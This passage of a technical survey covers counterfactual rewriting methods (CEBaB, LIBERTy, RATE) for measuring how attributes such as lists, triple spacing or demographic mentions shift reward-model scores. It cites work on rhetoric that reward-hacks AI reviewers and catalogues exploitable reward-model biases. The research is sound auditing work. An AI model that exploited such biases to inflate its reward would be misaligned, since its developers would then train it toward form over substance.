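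| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Approximate counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.61 | **0.44** |
| Conditional expectation | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-learner | **0.74** | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.80 | **0.59** | 0.73 |

No method predicted the size of an effect better than the approximate counterfactual baseline, and only INLP predicted the direction slightly better. The S-learner had the lowest L2 error, however, and the baseline's L2 error was only 14% below that of random predictions. The baseline did much better on a simpler task with two classes, positive and negative, where its L2 error was 0.19, compared with 0.31 for the S-learner and 0.51 for the conditional expectation.

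Most of the other methods lack information they would need. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM don't use the new value of the concept, so for a review that criticises the food, each gives the same result whether the editor adds praise or just deletes the criticism. The conditional expectation uses the new value but nothing else about the review. The approximate counterfactual and the S-learner use both the new value and the labels of the other aspects. *CEBaB* suggests that the baseline and INLP may also do well because both query the original classifier directly.

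*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* describes a more elaborate alternative to the S-learner. The method trains a copy of the classifier to predict what the original would output for the edited text. Its drawback is that every classifier needs its own copy.

### Matching instead of rewriting

The approximate counterfactual is a form of matching, in which an existing text stands in for the one that nobody wrote. If $m$ is the matched text, the error of the predicted effect is

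$$\big[\mathcal{N}(m)-\mathcal{N}(x_u^{c})\big]-\big[\mathcal{N}(x_u^{c'})-\mathcal{N}(x_u^{c})\big] = \mathcal{N}(m)-\mathcal{N}(x_u^{c'})$$

The original text's score cancels, so the error depends only on the difference between the scores of the match and the true counterfactual. The same holds for a machine-written substitute.

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* compares the two kinds of substitute on CEBaB. For rewriting, a language model changes one aspect of a review, and the prompt can name other aspects to keep fixed. For matching, the researchers trained a text encoder to place each review close to its machine-written counterfactuals and far from reviews in which the wrong aspect had changed. The match is the nearest real review with the desired value. The table gives the average error over three distances and five classifiers, first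 with one substitute for each review and then with the average of ten.

| Substitute | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT, given three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Match found by the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Match on predicted aspect labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was clearly more accurate, although matching can be up to 1,000 times faster. Averaging over several texts helped every method because the peculiarities of individual texts partly cancel out. The average of ten random reviews had a lower error than one review matched on all its labels. Adding more matches eventually stops helping because each one resembles the original less. With the trained encoder, the error on one classifier fell until about 20 matches, then rose, returning to the level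 of a single match at around 100.

The result favours rewriting partly because CEBaB's reference texts are themselves edits, and a language model that makes small edits will tend to produce similar texts. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) therefore built a benchmark without human edits. They defined a causal model of how concepts influence one another, used it to generate concept values, and had GPT-4o write a text from those values. To create the counterfactual, they changed one concept, updated every concept that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same background details and narrative template. The three datasets contain interviews with nurses, descriptions of symptoms and personal statements by job applicants, with texts of more than 300 words on average.

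On these texts, matching was more accurate than rewriting. The best matching method had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.45 for matching on predicted labels and 0.55 for rewriting by a language model. Toker and colleagues also tested how well each method identified which of two changes had the larger effect on a given output. The best matching method agreed with the reference 74% of the time, while rewriting agreed 49% of the time, which is about chance.

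Toker and colleagues conclude that good results on CEBaB showed mainly that language models imitate human editors well. But their benchmark may favour matching in a similar way, because the same generator produces the candidate and reference texts. The two benchmarks also define the counterfactual differently. In the job applications, changing the applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience. Even a rewriter who knows this has to guess whether education would change for a particular applicant.

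For reward models, the choice between these definitions depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know how adding a list to an existing answer changes its reward needs a small edit, as in CEBaB. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers, and an answer planned as a list may differ from a paragraph in more than its formatting. LIBERTy's approach is closer to this situation.

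### Effects on single questions and open lists of concepts

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured concept effects separately for each question to find out whether language models mention the concepts that influence their answers. They used a second language model to list the concepts in each question and then remove or replace them one at a time. They defined a concept's effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer distributions for the edited and original questions, averaged over the edits.

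One question described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked which of them was generally incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, 0.28 on GPT-3.5's and 0.03 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, all models from 2024 or earlier. What the men were doing had effects of 0.03, 0.37 and 0.03, in the same order. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned wealth, although it had the largest effect on that model's answers.

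With 50 sampled answers per question, separate estimates for each question would have been noisy, so Matton and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all 30 questions in the dataset. The model assumes that related concepts have effects of similar size but allows the direction to differ between questions. An auditor with only a few rewrites per prompt could pool data across prompts in the same way.

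Their measure is unsigned, so effects in opposite directions can't cancel. The equivalent for a reward model would be the mean of $|\tau_i|$. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, that mean is 0.38, while the average effect is 0.02. However, an unsigned measure doesn't show which prompts favour lists. Errors can't cancel either, so noisy rewrites will make even an irrelevant concept appear to have an effect.

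Auditors rarely know in advance which concepts matter. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, had a language model propose concepts that distinguish the classes it predicts. The same model then rewrote texts to change one concept at a time. They kept a rewrite only if it changed the intended concept and at most one or two others. This filter is useful for any audit, but a model that both writes and labels the texts may overlook unintended changes it made.

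He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, applied concept edits to reward models without a fixed list of concepts. They trained a language model to compare two responses to the same prompt and suggest a feature of the higher-scoring one that the reward model prefers. To test each suggestion, they added the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removed it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its reward. With the best explainer for one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3, adding the feature raised the reward for 65% of the suggestions, but only 48% passed both tests.

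For about 17% of the suggestions, the feature raised the reward of one response, but removing it from another response to the same prompt did not lower that response's reward. The feature's effect may depend on the rest of the response, or the rewriter may have failed to remove it cleanly. The tests can't distinguish these explanations, and they show only whether the reward moved in the expected direction, not by how much.

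### Applying these methods to a reward model

If the output is a single score and the concept changes from absent to present, the empirical ICaCE is the individual effect $\tau_i$. The L2 distance between an estimate and the true effect is then $|\hat\tau_i-\tau_i|$, and the cosine distance depends only on whether their signs agree. The norm difference is unsuitable on its own for grading estimates, because a prediction of −2 for a true effect of +2 would count as perfect.

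Individual effects vary in CEBaB partly because star ratings have a maximum. A review that already has five stars can't gain another when the food improves. A raw reward has no fixed maximum, so differences between individual effects on reward need another explanation.

CEBaB's use of human edits is harder to apply to responses from current language models. Its reviews are short, and workers received 25 cents for each edit. A model's response may contain several pages of argument or code, so changing one attribute without changing the rest takes much more time and skill. Auditors therefore mostly rely on machine rewrites.

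The four aspects of a restaurant visit also cover most of what determines a reviewer's rating, so two reviews with the same labels are fairly comparable. No short list of attributes covers most of what determines the rating of a response to an open-ended prompt. For example, two answers may have the same length, tone and formatting even though one of them is wrong.

Finally, CEBaB covers a single domain, and its texts have no prompts. Results from one domain may not hold in another. In LIBERTy, GPT-4o's sensitivity to gender was 0.59 when it predicted workplace violence against nurses and 0.21 when it assessed job applicants. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two tasks have different outputs.

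The missing prompts matter even more for matching. If an auditor matches responses to two different prompts, the prompts' arbitrary constants no longer cancel, so a valid match must answer the same prompt. Developers who sample many responses to each prompt already have candidates, but if every sampled answer to a how-to request contains a list, someone has to write the version without one.

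## Measuring the effect on a single response

Any unrequested edit by the rewriter can also change the reward. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber et al., ICML 2025) deals with this by rewriting every response twice.

### Rewriting there and back

For an answer that contains a list, the rewriter, a language model, first produces a flipped version without the list. It then rewrites the flipped version to have a list again, which gives a restored version. The reward model scores both rewrites. The auditor estimates the list's effect by subtracting the flipped version's score from the restored version's score, without using the original answer's score.

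For an answer without a list, the flipped version has the list and the restored version lacks it, so the auditor subtracts the other way round. If $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ stands for a rewrite of $y$ in which the attribute has the value $w$, the RATE difference is

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } A_i=1\\[4pt] R\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if } A_i=0 \end{cases}$$

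The mean of $\delta_i$ over the responses that originally had the attribute estimates the ATT, the mean over the others estimates the ATU, and the mean over all of them estimates the average effect.

Edits that both versions share, such as corrected spelling, cancel out in this difference. The method is also cheap, as Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite each of 25,000 film reviews twice.

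### Tests with a known answer

Single rewriting compares the original review with its flipped version. In the experiment where film reviews that began with a vowel contained typos, this method erred in the same direction as the simple comparison of labelled reviews. The flipped versions no longer had the typos, so an opening vowel appeared to lower the reward. RATE's estimate stayed near zero, the correct value, however many typos the reviews contained.

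Reber and colleagues also print ten sample reviews with scores from another reward model, ArmoRM. The table shows four of them, and its last two columns give the score with an opening vowel minus the score without one.

| Opening of the review | Original | Flipped | Restored | Single rewriting | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine that you aer asked" | 0.0642 | 0.0961 | 0.0950 | −0.0319 | −0.0011 |
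| "Up until the last 20 minutes, I aws" | 0.0789 | 0.1091 | 0.1100 | −0.0302 | +0.0009 |
| "this movie is similar to Darkness Falls" | 0.0811 | 0.0958 | 0.0954 | +0.0147 | +0.0004 |
| "Back of Beyond" | 0.0993 | 0.1053 | 0.0982 | +0.0060 | +0.0071 |

Over all ten reviews, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.015 with single rewriting and 0.003 with RATE. The true individual effects should all be close to zero, so almost all of the remaining 0.003 is rewriting noise. For most attributes, nobody knows the individual effects, so the spread of $\delta_i$ alone doesn't show how much of it is noise.

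Two further experiments tested only average effects. In one, Reber and colleagues treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length on its scores, which should be small. As they made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive, RATE's estimate stayed constant, while the estimate from single rewriting drifted slightly below zero. In the other, they measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores while strengthening the link between helpfulness and complexity. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, but RATE's varied less.

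### What holds for one response

The theorem behind RATE sorts the features of a response into three kinds. $A$ is the attribute. $Z$ stands for features that the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic and the language. $\xi$ stands for features that the rewriter may change without being told to, such as spelling and grammar. There are two assumptions:

1. Each rewrite draws new values of $\xi$ from one distribution, which is the same whether the rewriter adds the attribute or removes it.
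2. The reward is a sum in which $\xi$ has its own term:

$$R(x,y) = R_{A,Z}(x,A,Z) + R_\xi(x,\xi)$$

If $\xi_1$ and $\xi_0$ are the incidental features of the versions with and without the attribute, the RATE difference is

$$\delta_i = \tau_i + \big[R_\xi(x_i,\xi_1) - R_\xi(x_i,\xi_0)\big]$$

The bracket averages to zero because both of its terms come from the same distribution. The theorem is about average effects, but its proof holds the prompt and the response fixed, so the proof also applies to single responses. If an auditor repeatedly rewrote one response to change the attribute and then rewrote the result to change it back, the mean difference in reward would approach $\tau_i$.

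One run gives $\delta_i$, which is $\tau_i$ plus an error. Suppose incidental features change the reward of each version with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The error in $\delta_i$ then has a standard deviation of about 0.7, because both versions contribute. If the true effect is +0.3 and the errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of runs will have the wrong sign. The error disappears only if the rewriter makes exactly the same incidental edits in both directions.

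*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to create pairs of responses for 100 prompts per attribute, and reported a skew rate, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the attribute. The rate was 89.5% for lists and other structure, and 60.1% for verbosity. Noise pulls such a rate towards 50%. If every response had a true effect of +0.3 in the example above, the true skew rate would be 100%, but the measured rate would be about 66%. A rate near 60% can therefore come from a weak preference on nearly all prompts or from opposite preferences on different prompts.

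The assumptions fail outright on some responses. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples for helpfulness, the original response summarized treatments for anxiety and scored 0.164. The rewriter made it unhelpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. The rewriter could not then recover the deleted content, so its "helpful" version asked the user for more details and scored 0.040. The RATE difference is therefore −0.007, which would mean that helpfulness slightly lowered the reward. The single-rewrite difference of +0.117 is much more believable for this response.

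A sentiment sample went wrong in another way. An answer that called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup was labeled "negative", and making it positive changed the score by only 0.002. To restore the supposedly negative sentiment, the rewriter then called the soup a disappointing example, which produced a RATE difference of 0.052. That difference measures the effect of a much stronger change than the original called for. A few such cases may barely affect an average over thousands of responses, but they will appear near the top and bottom of a list ranked by $\delta_i$. Comparing each restored version with its original should catch most of them.

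### Errors that cancel only in the whole set

RATE's first assumption is strict because it requires incidental edits to follow the same distribution for every response. To estimate the average effect, it is enough for the errors to cancel out across the evaluation set, even if they don't cancel out within each group.

Suppose a list truly raises the reward by 1.0 point on every prompt. When the rewriter adds a list to a how-to answer, it also tends to add a missing step, which raises the reward by another 0.4 points. When it adds a list to an answer about a matter of opinion, it tends to drop a qualification, which lowers the reward by 0.4 points. It makes neither change when it removes a list.

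| | True effect | Error | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How-to requests (half the set) | 1.0 | +0.4 | 1.4 |
| Opinion questions (half the set) | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Whole set | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The average is exactly right, but the auditor would wrongly conclude that lists raise reward more than twice as much on how-to requests as on other requests. More prompts would only make this difference look more certain. The average is also right only for this mix of requests, and would be 1.24 if 80% were how-to requests.

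Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording, so researchers should compare its effect with that of a harmless paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. The language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when they changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. When they repeated an earlier study of medical advice with a paraphrase baseline, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect.

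For a reward model, an auditor could have the rewriter paraphrase each response without changing the attribute, then compare the reward differences by type of prompt. The spread within each type indicates how noisy the rewriting is for those prompts. But paraphrasing can't expose errors that the rewriter makes only when it changes the attribute, such as adding an extra step whenever it makes a list. To find those, the auditor has to compare the flipped and restored versions within each type for length, number of claims, and anything else that might have changed.

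The auditor can also adjust for such differences. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generate texts by strengthening a feature inside a language model. They consider it unrealistic to assume that the texts' other features stay balanced, so they control for them using an embedding, a numerical representation of the text. Because a full embedding also reveals whether the text has the attribute, controlling for it would leave no comparable texts with and without the attribute. They therefore first remove the part of the embedding that the attribute predicts. They prove that the remaining bias in a conditional effect is at most $2LD$, where $D$ measures how much the other features still differ between the two sets of texts, and $L$ is the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of that difference. With $L=0.5$ and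 $D=0.2$, each group's effect could be off by up to 0.2 points, so bias could explain a gap of up to 0.4 between two groups. It could therefore account for a gap of 0.3 but not one of 0.8. In practice, $L$ and $D$ are hard to determine.

### Two rewrites of the same original

In RATE, the restored version passes through the rewriter twice and the flipped version only once. If the second pass adds polish that raises the reward by 0.1 points, the estimated ATT is 0.1 too high and the ATU 0.1 too low. These errors cancel in a set where half the responses have the attribute. The conditional effect is 0.06 too high in a group where 80% have it, and 0.06 too low in a group where 20% do.

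Making both versions directly from the original avoids this. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 120 machine learning conference submissions. Two language models rewrote each paper in opposite directions along six dimensions of style, for example with bolder or more cautious claims of novelty, and five language models then reviewed the results. Highlighting a paper's contributions raised its overall score by 0.19 on average, and weaving them into the text raised it by 0.05. The second gain suggests that rewriting itself helps, so the difference of 0.14 between the two versions is a better estimate of the effect of highlighting than 0.19.

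The original is a poor baseline for another reason. In the same study, papers with low original scores tended to score higher after rewriting, while those with high original scores tended to score lower. An auditor who compared rewrites with originals and grouped the results by original score could mistake this pattern for an effect that depends on quality.

Using two rewrites doesn't remove the rewriter's influence. Li and colleagues found that emphasising the evidence rather than playing it down raised scores by 0.30 with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter and by 0.63 with Opus 4.8, under the same review instructions. Another problem is that when an answer already has a list, asking for a version with a list may produce a more elaborate list or the unchanged original.

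### When the effect depends on what the rewriter changes

RATE's second assumption, additivity, allows the effect of a list to differ between prompts and to depend on features that the rewriter doesn't change, such as the topic or, with a careful rewriter, whether the facts are correct. It rules out any dependence on features that the rewriter changes.

The following invented scores break the assumption, because a list adds more to a clean text than to a misspelled one.

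| | Without a list | With a list | Effect of a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, with typos | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Corrected wording | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

If the original has typos and no list, $\tau_i$ is 0.5. The rewriter corrects the typos in both versions, so RATE gives $4.5-3.0=1.5$. Repeating RATE doesn't reduce the error, because every run gives 1.5. Single rewriting gives $4.5-1.0=3.5$, which is even further off. In general, RATE measures the average effect in texts with the rewriter's $\xi$, not the effect in the original with its own $\xi$.

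The error also hides effect modifiers. Suppose an auditor compares misspelled originals with clean ones to learn whether typos change the effect of a list. The rewriter removes the typos, so RATE gives 1.5 for both groups. To study such a feature, the auditor has to keep it in the rewrites, for instance by inserting the same typos into both versions afterwards.

The effect measured in rewritten text is the wrong quantity for a developer who wants to know how the reward model treats the policy's current responses, unless the rewrites resemble those responses. Each original and its restored version have the same value of the attribute, so a difference between their scores suggests that rewriting changed something else that affects the reward. When Reber and colleagues compared these scores for sentiment in a dataset of chatbot responses, the whole distribution of ArmoRM scores had shifted.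 Such a shift is harmless under additivity, but otherwise the measured effects may be those for a different kind of text from the original responses.

### Separating real variation from noise

A single difference per response cannot show whether a list suits some responses better than others or whether the rewriter was just inconsistent. Repeating the rewrite can. Let $d_{ik}$ be the difference from the $k$-th run on response $i$:

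$$d_{ik} = \tau_i + e_{ik}, \qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

Each run has to start from the original and go there and back. Restoring the same flipped version $K$ times would carry that version's errors into every difference. If the errors are independent, average zero for each response and have variance $\sigma_e^2$, the mean $\bar d_i$ of the $K$ differences has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d_i) = \operatorname{Var}(\tau_i) + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}$$

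The auditor can estimate $\sigma_e^2$ from the disagreement between runs on the same response and subtract the noise. With two runs per response, the estimate for each response is half the squared difference between the runs, and averaging these estimates over all responses gives a stable figure.

Suppose the means of two runs have a variance of 1.5 across responses, and the within-response variance is 1.2. The variance of the true effects is then

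$$1.5 - \frac{1.2}{2} = 0.9$$

The reliability, the share of the measured variance that is real, is $0.9/1.5=0.6$. It would be 0.43 with one run per response, 0.75 with four and 0.86 with eight.

Ignoring the noise overstates how often an attribute lowers reward. If the average effect is 1.0 and both the true effects and the noise are normally distributed, 21% of the measured means will be negative, compared with only 15% of the true effects.

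The responses with the most extreme measurements are the most misleading, because they tend to have extreme errors as well as extreme effects. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each measurement towards the average in proportion to the noise:

$$\hat\tau_i = \bar d + \lambda\,(\bar d_i - \bar d), \qquad \lambda = \text{reliability}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average over all responses. Suppose two runs on one response give −1.3 and −2.7, a mean of −2.0. With an average effect of 1.0 and a reliability of 0.6, the shrunken estimate is

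$$1.0 + 0.6 \times (-2.0-1.0) = -0.8$$

The list probably lowers the reward of this response, but by less than half the raw figure. Assuming normality, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.6, so there is about a 91% probability that the true effect is negative. If the response belongs to a type of prompt with a different average effect, shrinking the estimate towards that average is better.

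Shrunken estimates are useful for picking out responses, but they vary less than the true effects. In the example, their variance is 0.54, while the variance of the true effects is 0.9. An auditor should use the corrected variance to report how much effects vary.

Repeated runs cost money that could go towards more responses. With a budget of 200 runs, the average effect has a sampling variance of 0.0105 if the auditor rewrites 200 responses once each, and 0.015 if they rewrite 100 responses twice each. An auditor who needs only group averages should therefore cover more responses. One who also wants to separate noise from real variation across responses needs at least two runs for each response in a subset.

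The correction doesn't remove errors that the rewriter repeats in every run. If the rewriter adds the same unrequested sentence along with a list in all $K$ runs, the resulting error doesn't show up in the within-response variance, so the calculation counts it as part of the true effect. More runs of the same rewriter won't reveal this error, but using a different rewriter might.

### Agreement between rewriters

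Wang and colleagues had three language models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, make the same edits to the same responses. Across 4,320 responses, the reward differences from any two rewriters correlated at 0.51 to 0.53. If the rewriters' errors were independent and of similar size, this correlation would equal the reliability of a single rewrite. About half of the measured variance would then be real, and averaging the reward differences from all three rewriters would raise the reliability to about 0.76.

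The rewriters' agreement across the 4,320 responses must come mainly from differences between responses within an attribute, rather than from some of the 17 attributes having larger effects than others. The average effects for each attribute are almost uncorrelated between GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and they vary much less than the individual differences do. The agreement may not be equally strong for every attribute, though. Judging by the confidence intervals, four of the 17 account for more than half of the variance and so largely determine the correlation.

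Shared habits could make the rewriters' agreement look better than it is. Language models from different companies learn from similar text, so they may all tend to correct grammar or add a polite phrase. If all three rewriters improve the same clumsy answer in the same way, the reward differences they produce will rise together for a reason unrelated to the attribute. If 0.2 of the 0.5 correlation came from shared habits, the reliability would be only 0.3.

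Sharing the original among rewriters can also inflate the correlation between their differences. Most of the responses lacked the attribute to begin with, so Wang and colleagues could use the original as the version without it, and its score entered the differences for all three rewriters. If the rewriters had ignored the original and each written a fresh answer with an independent score, any two differences would still have shared the original's score. Their correlation would have been exactly 0.5 if all the scores varied equally. The rewrites in this study were much closer to the originals than that, so this extreme case doesn't apply, but a correlation of 0.5 is still weaker evidence than it appears. If each rewriter produced both versions, no score would appear in two differences.

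Rewriters' results can also differ because they interpret an attribute differently. The three rewriters gave average effects of 0.96, 0.93 and 0.88 for ending an answer with the exact phrase "Hope this helps!", but 6.37, 0.27 and 0.99 for using long bullet points instead of short, punchy lines. The standard instruction also told them to keep the response at about the same length, which is hard to do with longer bullet points, and they may have handled this in different ways. Wang and colleagues counted an effect as established only if the results from at least two of the three rewriters supported it, so the effect of long bullet points did not qualify, despite one rewriter's average of 6.37.

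They also compared the overall distributions of reward differences for four attributes and found them similar for most. This is a weaker check than the correlation, because two rewriters could produce identical distributions even if the responses that gain reward with one all lose it with the other.

### Checking the rewrites

Wang and colleagues also checked the texts. GPT-5 mini rated pairs of responses from 1 to 10 on whether they differed only in the intended attribute, and the vast majority scored 9 or 10. In another test, a language model compared an original response with its rewrite and guessed which attribute had changed. Its guess usually matched the rewriting instruction.

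GPT-5 mini was both the judge and one of the three rewriters. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), which also used one model to write and review its rewrites, warns that a model can miss the same problems in both roles, and reports that people inspected a small sample. A judge may also dismiss as minor an edit that changes the reward a lot. For example, putting three spaces between words leaves every word unchanged, but on questions about politics it raised Skywork-V2-8B's reward by at least 1.0 point on average with each of the three rewriters.

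*VoirDire* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of several language-model judges, divides the error in an effect measured with rewrites into accidental changes to the quality being judged, other unintended edits, and random variation in the judge. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so the random variation drops out. According to *VoirDire*, checks on the rewrites don't have to eliminate the other two errors, as long as those errors are small relative to the intended change. For a comparison between types of prompt, they have to be small relative to the difference in the effect between types, which may be much smaller than the effect itself.

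## Effects that depend on the prompt

Wang and colleagues tested lists and six other formats on Skywork-V2-8B, each on 512 mixed prompts and on 64 how-to prompts. The table shows the mean change in reward when each format is present, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Format | Mixed prompts | How-to prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 ± 0.09 | +1.04 ± 0.17 | +0.65 |
| List | +0.02 ± 0.14 | +2.30 ± 0.28 | +2.28 |
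| Affirmative phrase | −0.48 ± 0.08 | −0.86 ± 0.16 | −0.38 |
| Italics | −0.60 ± 0.10 | −0.74 ± 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Link | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 | +0.74 |
| Exclamation mark | −1.02 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.18 | +0.38 |
| Emoji | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 | +0.72 |

On the mixed prompts, bold text was the only format that raised the reward. On the how-to prompts, lists raised it too, by more than twice as much as bold text, and the penalty for links almost disappeared. Every difference in the last column except the one for italics is larger than its margin of error.

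Only the how-to prompts are synthetic, though, so some of the difference may come from how the prompts are phrased.

### One attribute on twenty topics

Another test by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem because language models wrote all of its prompts in the same way. For each of twenty topics, one model came up with situations and another wrote prompts that a user might send in them. The attribute was three spaces between words instead of one. The table gives its mean effect on the reward for each topic, based on 240 cases each. The margins of error are between 0.22 and 0.45.

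| Topic | Effect | Topic | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.37 | Belief in a subtle misconception | +0.41 |
| The assistant's consciousness | +2.31 | How-to guide | +0.25 |
| Odd but harmless request | +1.43 | Emotional support | +0.20 |
| Opinion on politics | +1.39 | Meaning of a dream | −0.67 |
| Opinion on a moral dilemma | +1.30 | Critique of the user's text | −0.97 |
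| Ideas for TikTok | +1.21 | Simple webpage | −1.21 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 | High-school maths | −1.42 |
| Creative writing | +0.82 | Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Help with unethical behaviour | +0.59 | Explanation of a scientific concept | −2.34 |
| Made-up events | +0.53 | Workplace email | −3.68 |

Triple spacing clearly raised the reward on eleven topics and clearly lowered it on seven. The mean effect over the twenty topics is only 0.07, but the standard deviation between topics is 1.57. Sampling error accounts for about 1% of the variance between topics. Rewriting noise is also unlikely to explain the variation, because adding spaces is a mechanical edit and the three rewriters produced almost identical distributions of reward differences on the political prompts.

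It is harder to say what the topics with positive effects have in common. Wang and colleagues observe that the effect was usually positive on conversational prompts that ask for plain text. The negative effects on webpages and Python code, where extra spaces could also cause real problems, fit this pattern. But the two most negative effects are on a workplace email and a short explanation of a scientific concept, which are also plain text.

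The effect may vary by topic partly because different topics lead to different kinds of response. Several of the printed responses to conspiracy prompts, for example, are one-line refusals such as "I can't help with that." If triple spacing raises the reward of a refusal but lowers that of a full email, the topic would appear to matter even if the reward did not depend on the prompt. An effect that varies by topic is still a conditional effect, and a developer can use it to predict where the problem will occur. Testing whether the prompt itself is responsible requires scoring the same responses under different prompts.

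### A shift in level or a change in worth

Changing the prompt while keeping the response fixed can change the score for two reasons. The new prompt may raise or lower the scores of all responses by the same amount, which leaves the effect of each attribute unchanged. Or it may change how much an attribute affects the score, so that some responses gain more than others.

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 127 questions without any information about the user. Three reward models then scored each answer seven times, once with no user profile in the prompt and once with each of six profiles. A profile of an anxious, distressed user raised ArmoRM's scores by 0.76 standard deviations, but lowered those of an earlier Skywork model by 1.12 and those of a DeBERTa model by 1.08. Harry and colleagues conclude that a language model trained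 with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise vulnerable users, while one trained with Skywork would learn to neglect them.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment. It used only one response per question, so the profile could have changed the reward by the same amount for every possible response to a given question. Such a change would leave the optimal policy under the standard training objective unchanged. Testing whether a profile changes which answers a reward model scores higher requires at least two responses per question.

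*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that can separate the two. Demir and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a white or a black person, or a man or a woman. For this test they used the 1,737 pairs where the difference should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored every response under both prompts. They kept only responses with no demographic words to swap, so the response text was identical under both prompts.

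| Mean difference in reward | White minus black prompt | Male minus female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Responses written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Responses written for the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The same text scored higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of cases and higher under the male prompt in 73.8%. The last two rows make it possible to split the difference into two parts. Let $c$ be a constant gap in favour of the white prompt, and let $b$ be a bonus that a response earns under the prompt for which it was written. Responses written for the white prompt then differ by $c+b$ and responses written for the black prompt by $c-b$, so

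$$c = \frac{0.331+0.153}{2} = 0.242, \qquad b = \frac{0.331-0.153}{2} = 0.089$$

For gender, $c$ is 0.234 and $b$ is 0.146.

The constant gap is a shift in level. It looks alarming, but it drops out whenever a training method compares responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does. The bonus does not drop out. Call the two prompts $w$ and $k$, and let $\bar R(w,Y_k)$ be the mean score under the white prompt of responses written for the black prompt. Then

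$$\big[\bar R(w,Y_w)-\bar R(w,Y_k)\big]-\big[\bar R(k,Y_w)-\bar R(k,Y_k)\big] = (c+b)-(c-b) = 2b$$

Each bracket is the score advantage, under one prompt, of responses written for the white prompt over those written for the black prompt. This advantage is 0.18 points larger when the prompt mentions a white person than when it mentions a black person. The corresponding difference for gender is 0.29 points. Training a policy on these scores therefore encourages it to answer the two prompts differently.

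These numbers are small compared with the 6-point range for triple spacing, but the prompts differed by only a word or two, and the responses contained no demographic words. The bonus also captures only one way the prompt can change a response's reward. The absolute difference for a single response averaged 0.51 points for race and 0.44 for gender, about twice the average difference. Some of that variation comes from pairs of prompts with different constant gaps, and some may come from further interactions between prompt and response.

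### Why the prompt cannot be left out

A reward model could safely omit the prompt only if the prompt and the response contributed separate terms to the reward. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use conciseness to show how the two can interact.

Let $z$ measure how concise a response is, and let the reward be

$$R = \begin{cases}\beta_0\,(z-\gamma_0)^2 & \text{for a summary}\\ \beta_1\,(z-\gamma_1)^2 & \text{for creative writing}\end{cases}$$

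When $\beta$ is negative, the reward is highest at $z=\gamma$ and falls on both sides. The best level for a summary, $\gamma_0$, is more concise than the best level for creative writing, $\gamma_1$.

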